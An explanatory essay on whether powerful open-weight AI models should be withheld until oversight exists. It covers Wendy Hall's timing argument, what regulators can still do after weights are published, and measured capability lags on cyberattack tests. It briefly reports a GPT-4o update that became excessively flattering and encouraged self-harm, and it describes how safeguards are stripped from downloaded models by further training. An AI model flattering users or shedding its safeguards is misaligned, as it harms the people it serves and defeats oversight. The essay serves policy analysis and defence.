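# Should regulation come before the release of powerful open-weight AI models? The timing argument and the time needed to build oversight

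## Open-weight models and Wendy Hall's argument for regulating first

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Meta in the United States and DeepSeek in China have published models this way, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them. Researchers and companies disagree about whether developers should hold back the most capable models until there are laws to govern them and public bodies able to test them. In January 2024, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, argued for holding them back. The university says the United Nations appointed her to its advisory body on AI in 2023. Her argument rests partly on risk and partly on timing, as she said that AI at human level was still many years away, which left time to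 regulate.

### Weights, closed services and open source

A language model computes its output through a long, fixed sequence of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations, and a large model has billions of them. They start out random. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough repetitions, the weights encode the model's abilities.

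Nearly all the expense is in finding those numbers. In January 2024, Meta planned to buy 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At an average of about $30,000 each, according to Futurism (2024), they would cost about $10.5 billion. The finished weights are a file that can be copied like any other. Someone who has the file needs only enough hardware to run it, not the training data or the chips that produced it.

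A closed model's weights stay on servers run by the developer or by a cloud company that hosts the model under licence, and users send their requests to those servers. Because every request passes through them, staff can log what people ask, block some requests, suspend accounts, fix a fault for everyone at once or switch the model off. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control. People can then run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can't monitor its use, and train it further on data of their choosing, which may remove its safeguards (training, filters and monitoring against harmful use).

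In software, "open source" means code that anyone may inspect, change and pass on. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent would include the training code and a proper account of the training data as well as the weights. Llama 2, the language model Meta published in July 2023, did not meet this standard. Axios (2023), in *Meta's double-headed Llama*, noted that it was not technically open source, although anyone could use it and see much of its code. One academic whose reaction the Science Media Centre collected complained that Meta had not made clear what the training dataset was, and that outsiders therefore could not look for biases in it. Most people in the public argument, including Hall and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, still say "open source" when they mean open-weight.

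Open and closed models differ in who controls them, which is only loosely related to how capable they are. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper that argues for selective openness, OpenAI and DeepSeek announced comparable models in early 2025. OpenAI's was closed and DeepSeek's was open-weight. Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic had released new closed models that clearly outperformed their predecessors.

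"Powerful" is harder to define. Hall spoke of "very powerful AI systems" and set no threshold. One option is to count frontier models, meaning the most capable in existence at a given date, but that threshold keeps changing. A frontier model of 2023 is ordinary three years later, though it is no more or less harmful. A threshold based on harm stays fixed, and California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, contains one. *Zooming In On AI* (Orzechowski, Touma and colleagues, 2026) summarises the law's definition of catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance that a developer's model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage to property. Possible causes include expert help with weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The law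 applies this definition to what large developers must publish about their risk management, but it can also be adapted to the question of release. A model would then count as powerful if it has at least one dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause harm on roughly that scale if someone misused it, even if the model is mediocre at most other things.

### The quarrel over Llama 2

Hall had raised the subject six months before her January remarks, when Meta made Llama 2 free for companies and researchers. In comments to the BBC that MyJoyOnline carried, she said she worried about how to regulate open-source models and that releasing them was "a bit like giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb." She also asked whether the industry could "be trusted to self-regulate" or would work with governments.

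Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called this hyperbole. In the radio interview reported by The Irish Times in *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* (2023), he said that the existential warnings concerned models that did not exist yet, and that the models Meta was publishing fell far short of those and were in many ways "quite stupid". He said Llama 2 could not even generate images, let alone build a bioweapon. He told Axios that tests with requests for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons material had turned up only "very marginal" issues.

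Clegg was answering a question about capability, and he was probably right about Llama 2, although the test results came from Meta, which had an interest in them. Hall, however, was asking about oversight. In a Royal Academy of Engineering interview later that year, *Professor Dame Wendy Hall FREng FRS*, she repeated the bomb comparison and asked whether people can get inside the black box, whether they can change the algorithms, and "Who is regulating the open-source versions?" Showing that one model is not capable enough to be dangerous does not answer these questions for a more capable one. Clegg did not defend publication in every case, having written the week before that safety sometimes calls for a closed model, and he noted that Meta did not open-source its models automatically. The remaining dispute was over when a model becomes dangerous enough to keep closed, and whether a company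 or a government should decide.

### The exchange of January 2024

On 18 January 2024 Zuckerberg announced in a post that Meta's long-term vision was to "build general intelligence, open source it responsibly, and make it widely available" (quoted in FOX 5 New York, *Mark Zuckerberg plans to build advanced AI, worrying experts*, 2024). To pursue this, he was bringing Meta's two main AI research groups closer together, and Llama 3 was already in training. In the accompanying video, which VentureBeat reported the same day, he said the next generation of services would need "full general intelligence", with advances in everything from reasoning and planning to coding and memory.

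This goal is commonly called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI at or above human level across most intellectual tasks, though definitions differ. Information Age noted that Zuckerberg gave no date for it. He also qualified his promise of openness, saying that Meta should make the technology "as widely available as we responsibly can". Several companies were trying to build AGI, but GZERO Media, in *Why Meta opened up*, described him as the only one saying he wanted to open-source it. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, gave a rationale for openness at the World Economic Forum that week, crediting open research for the speed of AI's progress over the past decade.

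Hall told the Guardian that the thought of open-source AGI coming out before anyone had worked out how to regulate it was "really very scary". She said it could do a great deal of harm in the wrong hands, and called it irresponsible for a company even to suggest the idea. In Information Age, which printed her fullest remarks on timing, she said she thought AGI in any form that mattered was "still many years away", so "we have time to put the regulation systems in place". Even so, Futurism quoted her as saying that it was "a matter of public safety" to move the work forward with some urgency.

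Andrew Rogoyski, a director of the Institute for People-Centred AI at the University of Surrey, also spoke to the Guardian. He acknowledged deep arguments on both sides about open-sourcing the models available at the time, and thought that doing the same with AGI "could be world-saving or catastrophic". He said such decisions should be made "by international consensus, not in the boardroom of a tech giant". This condition is more demanding than Hall's and would likely take longer to meet, because a single state can pass a law on release, but an international consensus has to include governments that see an advantage in publishing.

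### What became of the pledge

Meta has since gone back and forth on open releases. In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a post on "personal superintelligence", AI beyond human level that works for an individual's own goals, and wrote that the company might need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Fortune (2025) took this as a possible sign that Meta would scale back its open releases. In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark, the successor to its Llama 4 model, as a closed model (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*). Four months later it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*). The same month Zuckerberg explained why he favours open source in a 6,500-word essay (Fortune, 2026).

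He had business reasons too. Platformer observed that the essay's policy proposals closely match Meta's commercial interests. For instance, Zuckerberg wants to keep export controls on advanced chips, which give Meta's open-weight models an advantage over Chinese rivals. The word "responsibly" in the original pledge was loose enough to cover both the caution of 2025 and the renewed enthusiasm of 2026. Given these business reasons, it would be unwise to read either as a settled judgment about safety.

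The field has also changed. In January 2024, Meta was the only leading developer promising to publish AGI, so a rule that bound Meta would have covered every leading developer making that promise. By April 2026, Hall was telling British MPs that the Chinese were making "an awful lot of their stuff open source".

### Hall on timing since 2024

Hall made that remark on 14 April 2026, in evidence recorded in the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Her view of the timing had barely changed. "I am one of the people who think that we have time," she told the MPs, arguing that AI was not advancing as quickly as the companies claimed. She was equally sceptical of Anthropic's description of its new model, Mythos, as too dangerous to release. Companies "cry wolf all the time", she said, recalling that OpenAI had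 made a similar announcement in February 2019.

Hall was also concerned about release itself. She said companies could put out anything they liked, and that it was "like we are running an experiment that we cannot undo". She wanted specialists to test and evaluate products before release, and thought Britain could lead an industry in this work. Her complaint covered all AI products, including closed ones that a company can still withdraw. It applies more strongly to open weights, which can't be withdrawn once published. But she does not oppose open-weight models as such. She told the committee that she would love to let her students use a Chinese open model, and regretted that research-security rules prevented it.

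An MP asked how to decide what should be released. Hall replied that there was no quick answer, "because we do not know yet", and that the science was still evolving. A law that requires tests will do little until someone knows which tests to run and what result should stop a release. By Hall's account, that knowledge was still being developed more than two years after she had first said there was time.

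Some weeks later she discussed AGI in public with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of it by 2030 at 50%. In *The Future of AI* (2026), a transcript of the event, Hall doubts that date but says that, if it is right, the world would have "four years to sort out global governance of AI". (The transcript attributes this passage to Hassabis, evidently by mistake, since the speaker rejects the forecast he defends.) Hassabis replied that even four years was not a lot and ten would be better.

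In July 2026, Hall and the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argued in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) that technology was outpacing regulatory efforts and that the world urgently needed an international AI agency. Hall may not have changed her mind since April, when she said "we have time". In April she was comparing the speed of the technology with the companies' publicity, and in July with the speed of governments. Technology can advance more slowly than its makers claim and still outpace legislatures. But her original argument depends on governments keeping up with the technology, and in July she argued that they were not.

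### The argument in four premises

Hall has never laid her case out step by step. Put together from her statements, it runs as follows.

1. The release of a model's weights cannot be undone.
2. A sufficiently capable model could do great harm in the wrong hands.
3. Oversight can reduce that harm only if it exists before the release.
4. There is time to build that oversight before such a model is ready to publish.

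The conclusion is that developers should not publish powerful models until oversight is in place, and that governments should start building it now.

The first premise is that the developer cannot recall a model once enough people have copies of the file. The second, which Clegg attacked in 2023, is about capability. As worded, it claims only that some possible model would be dangerous. To justify delaying an actual release, one would also have to show marginal risk, meaning that the release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other tools.

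The "oversight" in the third premise must happen before release. It requires rules, and people to apply them, that allow someone to test a model and delay or forbid its release before the weights are public. A body that only investigates harm afterwards would not satisfy the premise. Britain does not have this pre-release oversight. ITPro, in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reported a parliamentary committee's finding that developers deal with the country's AI Security Institute voluntarily, and that regulators have no power to test systems before release or to block their release.

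Hall's other views are in slight tension with this argument. In 2023 she warned against "all-encompassing regulation before we are aware of what we are regulating", and Linkomies, in *Dame Wendy Hall*, found her optimistic about Britain's sectoral approach, under which existing regulators each handle AI in their own field, though she expected regulation as well. A medical or financial regulator governs uses of a model, but the decision to publish weights comes before any use and belongs to no sector, so under a purely sectoral system no regulator would have authority over it. Hall's argument therefore needs at least one general rule, about release, even if sector regulators handle everything else.

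The first three premises already give a reason to wait. The fourth makes waiting easy, because a company loses nothing by promising not to publish a model that nobody can yet build. Without it, the same conclusion would require developers to hold back finished models for an unknown period, while competitors in other countries may go ahead, and users to forgo whatever good those models would have done. Someone might still defend that, but it is much harder to ask for than what Hall asked for in 2024.

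Hall supported the fourth premise by saying that AGI was many years away, but the second premise does not mention AGI. A model that could help a small group carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack would be dangerous in the relevant sense even if it were very bad at much of what people do. In June 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported a warning from Andrew Strait, a senior official at the AI Security Institute, that open models could soon have cyber capabilities similar to those of Mythos, the model over which Hall had accused the industry of crying wolf. Hall's own worry in 2023 was about Llama 2, which nobody considered AGI. Oversight therefore needs to be in place by the time the first open-weight model with a dangerous capability is ready to publish, and such a model could be ready before regulators are, even if Hall is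 right about AGI.

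## What regulators can and cannot do after weights are published

Even companies that publish their weights accept Hall's first premise, that a release cannot be undone. Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, co-wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. The framework calls releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. However, a government does not have to recall a model to limit what people do with it, so how much the premise matters depends on which other controls still work after release.

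### Controls over a closed model

In a 2026 case, Anthropic used several of its controls over Claude, a closed model. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It banned the accounts, reported them, and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards.

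The developer of an open-weight model can still monitor and ban customers of its own hosted version, but anyone it bans can download the weights instead. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect substitutes for monitoring downloaded copies, such as studying how people abuse comparable closed services and checking modified copies posted publicly. They acknowledge that these do not restore developers' ability to see how people use the model.

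After a model's weights are published, patches offer reasonable protection against accidents but almost none against deliberate misuse, because users choose whether to install them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, had made it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. If that model had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. A hospital using the model would probably do so, but someone who wanted the fault would keep the old file.

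A government can get a closed model withdrawn soon after release. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the department's letter arrived three days after Fable's launch. The apparent trigger was a concern that users could get around the model's safeguards.

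The measure was crude and the department never published it, but it took effect almost immediately and the government could relax it. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, a second letter exempted some trusted partners two weeks later, and Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on the Tuesday, a letter on the Friday could have shut down Anthropic's own service, but people worldwide would already have had copies.

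### Safeguards inside the weights

Since the developer no longer controls the servers, it might try to build protection into the model itself. Filters that check requests and answers are separate programs, so a person running the model at home can leave them out. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, but further training can undo the change. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, under a search term for versions with their refusals removed.

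Most people could not remove a model's safeguards themselves, but Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can do it and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download and run. A safeguard therefore has to withstand the most capable attacker who is willing to share the modified model.

Until recently, no method came close to making a model's safeguards withstand further training. Casper and colleagues report that when outside teams tested the best methods, the protection lasted at most several hundred training steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights). Anyone equipped to train a model could do that much training with very little work.

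A more promising approach is to prevent the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They used a program to remove documents related to biological threats from the training text, which took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. They trained some models from scratch on the filtered text and others on the full text, then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. Those models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of relevant text. This was more than ten times as much as earlier methods withstood, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

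The filtering by O'Brien and colleagues was a real advance, but there are reasons for caution. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, while the largest open-weight models now have several hundred times as many. The team measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but harmless material, so the results are weak evidence of whether someone could carry out an attack. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it with the question, and no combination of defences withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 training steps is not many in absolute terms. They expect the attacker's main obstacle to be finding good training material, and note that the set of documents and questions they used had cost its makers over $200,000.

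Filtering training data may become more or less effective as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a finer filter that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, and reports that filtering worked better on larger models. The paper cautions that this trend could reverse, since a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. It also advises against using filtering as the only safeguard.

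How well filtering works also depends on the subject. According to Casper and colleagues, it seems to work for whole areas of science, but not for simpler tendencies such as producing toxic language, and one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. They consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as hacking is to cyber defence. Learning to find software flaws in order to fix them also teaches much of what an attacker needs. Filtering is the most durable safeguard so far, but it is therefore least certain to work against cyberattacks, the danger that Andrew Strait of the AI Security Institute warned about in June 2026.

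Developers of specialised biology models already rely on filtering training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody had previously tested how well this protection resists tampering in such models.

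A developer has to do any filtering before training begins, which may be many months before release. A rule that requires filtering but applies only when a finished model is ready to publish therefore comes too late, unless regulators are willing to make the developer train the model again.

### What the law can still reach

Regulators can still take legal action against people and companies after weights are published, as Italy did against DeepSeek in January 2025. On 28 January, the country's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot how they handled personal data. They replied the next day that they did not operate in Italy, had removed their app from Italian app stores and were not subject to European data protection law. The Garante called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" in its press release on the case, *Intelligenza artificiale*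 (2025).

On 30 January the authority ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), lists several violations, including that the privacy policy was available only in English and did not properly explain the legal basis for using people's data, and that the companies had not appointed a representative in the European Union. The order took effect immediately, and disobeying it carried criminal penalties. By then the app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores, but registered users could still log in through the website.

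The order applies to data processing "in the context of the DeepSeek service" and does not mention the weights. As datenschutz notizen observed, the model and its code were freely available for anyone to use and modify. This mattered little for the authority's purposes, because a person in Milan who runs the model on their own computer sends no data to China. If the authority had instead been worried about what the model could help people do, restricting the chatbot would not have removed the danger. Downloads of DeepSeek's models have grown by nearly 1,000% since that month, according to a US government count cited by National Law Review. The figure is not specific to Italy, but it suggests that restrictions on a service do little to slow the spread of the weights.

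A regulator could order Hugging Face and other websites that distribute model weights to delete a model, and fewer people would then find it. Casper and colleagues write that ending service can make a model much less accessible, though nothing reliably stops people from using and sharing the copies they already have. They add that these platforms struggle to identify and remove models that break the platforms' rules. Part of the difficulty is telling whether a renamed file is a modified version of a forbidden model. Researchers are developing statistical tests for this, which would make deletion orders easier to enforce against websites that cooperate.

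Licences are a weak control on how people use published weights. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% came with an acceptable use policy, while 61.4% had permissive licences, which generally let people use a model for any purpose. Even where a policy exists, a court may find that the user never agreed to it. Copyright may not protect the weights either, because it requires a human author and a training program produces them. The developer also usually has no way to detect a breach. A licence may still influence a large company that wants to avoid a lawsuit, but it is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

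Commercial users are easier to regulate because they have addresses and assets, and often already have a regulator. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance that once an organisation holds the weights, the original provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable", as reported in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. The organisation may have to supply its own filters, access limits and human oversight, which a financial regulator could require of banks and a medical regulator could require of hospitals. Hall has praised this sectoral approach. It works about as well for open-weight models as for closed ones, but it only covers organisations that are trying to use a model legally.

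Liability has a similar limit. A court can order a company to pay for harm its model caused, and that prospect may make developers more careful before the next release. However, Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification in different countries, which makes it hard to decide who was responsible. Criminal law applies to anyone who uses a model in an attack, as it would with any other tool. Both liability and criminal law apply after the harm, so they are a poor substitute for prevention when dozens of people could die.

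Export controls are most useful before publication. A government can require a licence to send unpublished weights abroad, and posting them on a public website would count as sending them everywhere. Once the weights are public, the government has no shipment left to license, but it can still restrict the chips that run them. Khawam therefore argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models only at the right chokepoints. The Biden administration introduced controls on exporting certain models, but Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk that the Trump administration was not enforcing them.

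China may use the same power. In July 2026, Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about tighter export controls, possibly including limits on transferring weights overseas. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* reads a later proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of open models, not that it is doing so now. Such a control would amount to pre-release oversight, though a government could use it to protect its industry as easily as to protect the public. In the United States, it might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and calls for any licensing system to include free-speech protections in case they do.

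### Models too large to run at home

Some published models are so large that few people can run them, which gives regulators another point of control. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July 2026. At about half a byte each, the parameters take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, while an ordinary computer has a few dozen gigabytes of memory at most. K3 uses only a small share of its parameters at any moment, but all of them must stay in memory, as Business Standard's *Kimi K3's huge size keeps demand strong for AI memory and processors* explains.

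Estimates of the cost of running Kimi K3 differ. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要？*, estimated that 12 to 16 Nvidia H200 chips would be enough for practical use. He put the total cost at 100 to 200 million yen (very roughly $1 million), which he considered unrealistic for individuals but feasible for companies and research institutes. 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, estimated about 17 million yuan, or over $2 million, based on the official recommendation of at least 64 chips. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* expected cloud providers and larger companies to be the first to offer K3 at scale.

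For most people, K3 is a hosted service, and the host has much the same controls as the developer of a closed model. A law requiring hosts to use those controls would restore much of the control Moonshot gave up by publishing the weights. It would not restrain a foreign government or a rich criminal group with its own chips, and customers could move to hosts in countries without such a law. But far fewer organizations could host a model of this size than could use one, and Tse and colleagues accept that, at the frontier, this kind of misuse risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

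Control through hosts weakens over time. Raymond reports that people posted compressed versions of K3 soon after its release, though these still needed far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Control weakens more as developers learn to get the same abilities from smaller models. If, for illustration, the memory needed for K3's abilities halved every year, it would be about 44 gigabytes after five years. That fits in a well-equipped desktop computer, so a law on hosts would no longer prevent people from using those abilities privately. Regulators who rely on hosts need to know how fast the memory requirement is falling and have another measure in place before private use becomes practical.

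### Why irreversibility favours waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a decision of this kind, which was whether to develop a piece of wild land when the value of preserving it is uncertain. An owner who waits can still develop the land later, but an owner who develops it now can't restore it after learning that it was worth more untouched. Waiting therefore has a value, which economists call option value, because it lets the owner use what they learn in the meantime. A simple comparison of expected costs and benefits today leaves this value out.

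The same reasoning applies to publishing weights. Suppose a hypothetical model would bring benefits of 10 a year for two years. It has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and publishing it would then cause a loss of 150. A year of testing would show for certain whether it is dangerous. The developer can publish now, or test for a year and then publish only if the model is safe.

| Decision | Model is safe (90%) | Model is dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
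|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | 20 − 150 = −130 | 18 − 13 = 5 |
| Test for a year, then decide | 10 | 0 | 9 + 0 = 9 |

Publishing now is worth 5, so a developer who didn't consider waiting would publish. Waiting is worth 9, which is 4 more, because it avoids an expected loss of 15 and gives up 11 in expected benefits. If the possible loss were 110, the two choices would be equally good, and below that it would be better to publish at once. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to delay models that could do great harm, but not every model.

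A closed model with the same figures shows how much irreversibility matters. Suppose the loss would occur only in the second year, and the developer can withdraw the model as soon as tests reveal the danger. It can then release the model immediately, collect 10 in the first year, and continue in the second year if the model is safe, which is worth another 9. Releasing now is therefore worth 19, while waiting is still worth 9. The uncertainty is the same for both models, but the developer of the closed model does not need to wait for the test results because it can withdraw the model if they are bad.

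All of this assumes that waiting brings information or protection. If it brings neither, the developer faces the same risk a year later with only one year of benefits left. Publishing then would be worth 10 − 15 = −5. Never publishing would be worth 0, and publishing at the start would have been better than either.

Imperfect tests may be enough to make waiting the better choice, but in this example, tests that never raise false alarms must still catch the danger at least 71% of the time. It is unclear whether current tests are that reliable. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian MPs that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous, but "cannot show that it is safe."

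Even if a year's delay produced no test results, it would be worthwhile if hospitals, banks and software companies used the time to strengthen their defences enough to cut the possible loss from 150 to below 50. The figures also assume that the danger depends on this one release. If a foreign rival publishes an equally dangerous model during the year, the developer gives up a year of benefits and the harm may happen anyway.

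## How soon dangerous capabilities reach open-weight models

Researchers can only estimate when the first open-weight model with a dangerous capability will be ready to publish. Because the most capable models have so far been closed, researchers can take the date when a closed model first showed the capability and add the open-weight lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match it. If a closed model could first break into a certain kind of network in January and the lag is five months, an open-weight model should be able to do so around June.

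### How researchers measure the lag

The usual way to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones is to compare the release dates of models with similar scores. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index that combines several difficult benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. GLM-5.2 was still behind the frontier, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

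The lag measured on an open-weight model's release day is the shortest wait, and many capabilities take longer to arrive. Suppose one open-weight model comes out in June and matches the closed models of February, and the next comes out in September and matches those of May. Each is four months behind on its release day. But a capability that closed models first showed in March is missing from the June model, so it reaches open weights only in September, after six months.

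### What the measurements show

The best open-weight models trail the most capable models by a few months in general ability. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, the average lag was about three months in an October 2025 study and four months between January and May 2026. The average gap on Epoch's own capability index was about 7 points in the earlier study and 8 points in the later one. The difference is too small to show that open-weight models are falling further behind.

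In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the cyberattack skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro with those of earlier closed models, using two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, at four levels of difficulty from technical non-expert to expert. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it.

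The second kind of test was longer. In "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a model starts with a foothold and has to carry out a 32-step attack by itself. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer simulations than short tasks.

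Together, the tests showed a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns that the result covers only cyber capabilities and doesn't support conclusions about others.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a similar lag for cyberattacks and a longer one for general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched a closed model from four months earlier (February 2026) in cyber capabilities, but one from six months earlier (December 2025) in overall capabilities. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4-Pro lagged by about eight months overall.

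Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch, found that GLM-5.3, the August 2026 successor to GLM-5.2, matched the cyber scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch's figure for general ability is shorter, at four months. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI estimated a cyber lag of around four months for the same model. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a lag of 5.7 months, found by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested models against ten security professionals.

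| Source | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available | General | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
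| CAISI, via The Straits Times, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of benchmarks. Developers can train on public tests, or on material that resembles them, which makes a model look closer to the frontier than it is. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a well-known public programming benchmark, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 90%. On an unpublished programming benchmark that CAISI wrote itself, they scored 42% and 80%. The gap may be wider only because the private test is harder. But Z.AI had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly level at coding with Claude models newer than Opus 4.6, and CAISI found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on the unpublished test.

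For cyberattacks, all of the 2026 estimates fall between four and seven months. The groups used different tasks and still reached reasonably close estimates, although several of them tested the same few models.

### Testing the projection on Mythos Preview

The method can be checked against a capability that a closed model showed in April 2026. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which AISI had been using to test models. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

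Hall was not alone in thinking that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the sceptics' case, including the point that GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a fair argument against treating Mythos Preview as unique, but a second model with the same abilities gives no reason to expect them to reach open weights later. AISI, which does not sell models, also described the jump made by the two models as among the largest it had seen.

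Adding 4 to 7 months to April gives August to November 2026. Kimi K3, released as an open-weight model in July, could complete The Last Ones even before that. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* that it completed the attack in 1 of 10 attempts. On average, it reached step 17, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable US models. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to above 40%.

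K3 did worse at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. The two institutes gave it 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never wrote an exploit that would let an attacker run any code on the victim's machine, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3 therefore matched Mythos Preview's feat, but less reliably, and it was clearly weaker at exploit writing, one of the skills involved.

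When Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of further safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic then tested the model, and its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In those tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos, The Straits Times reported.

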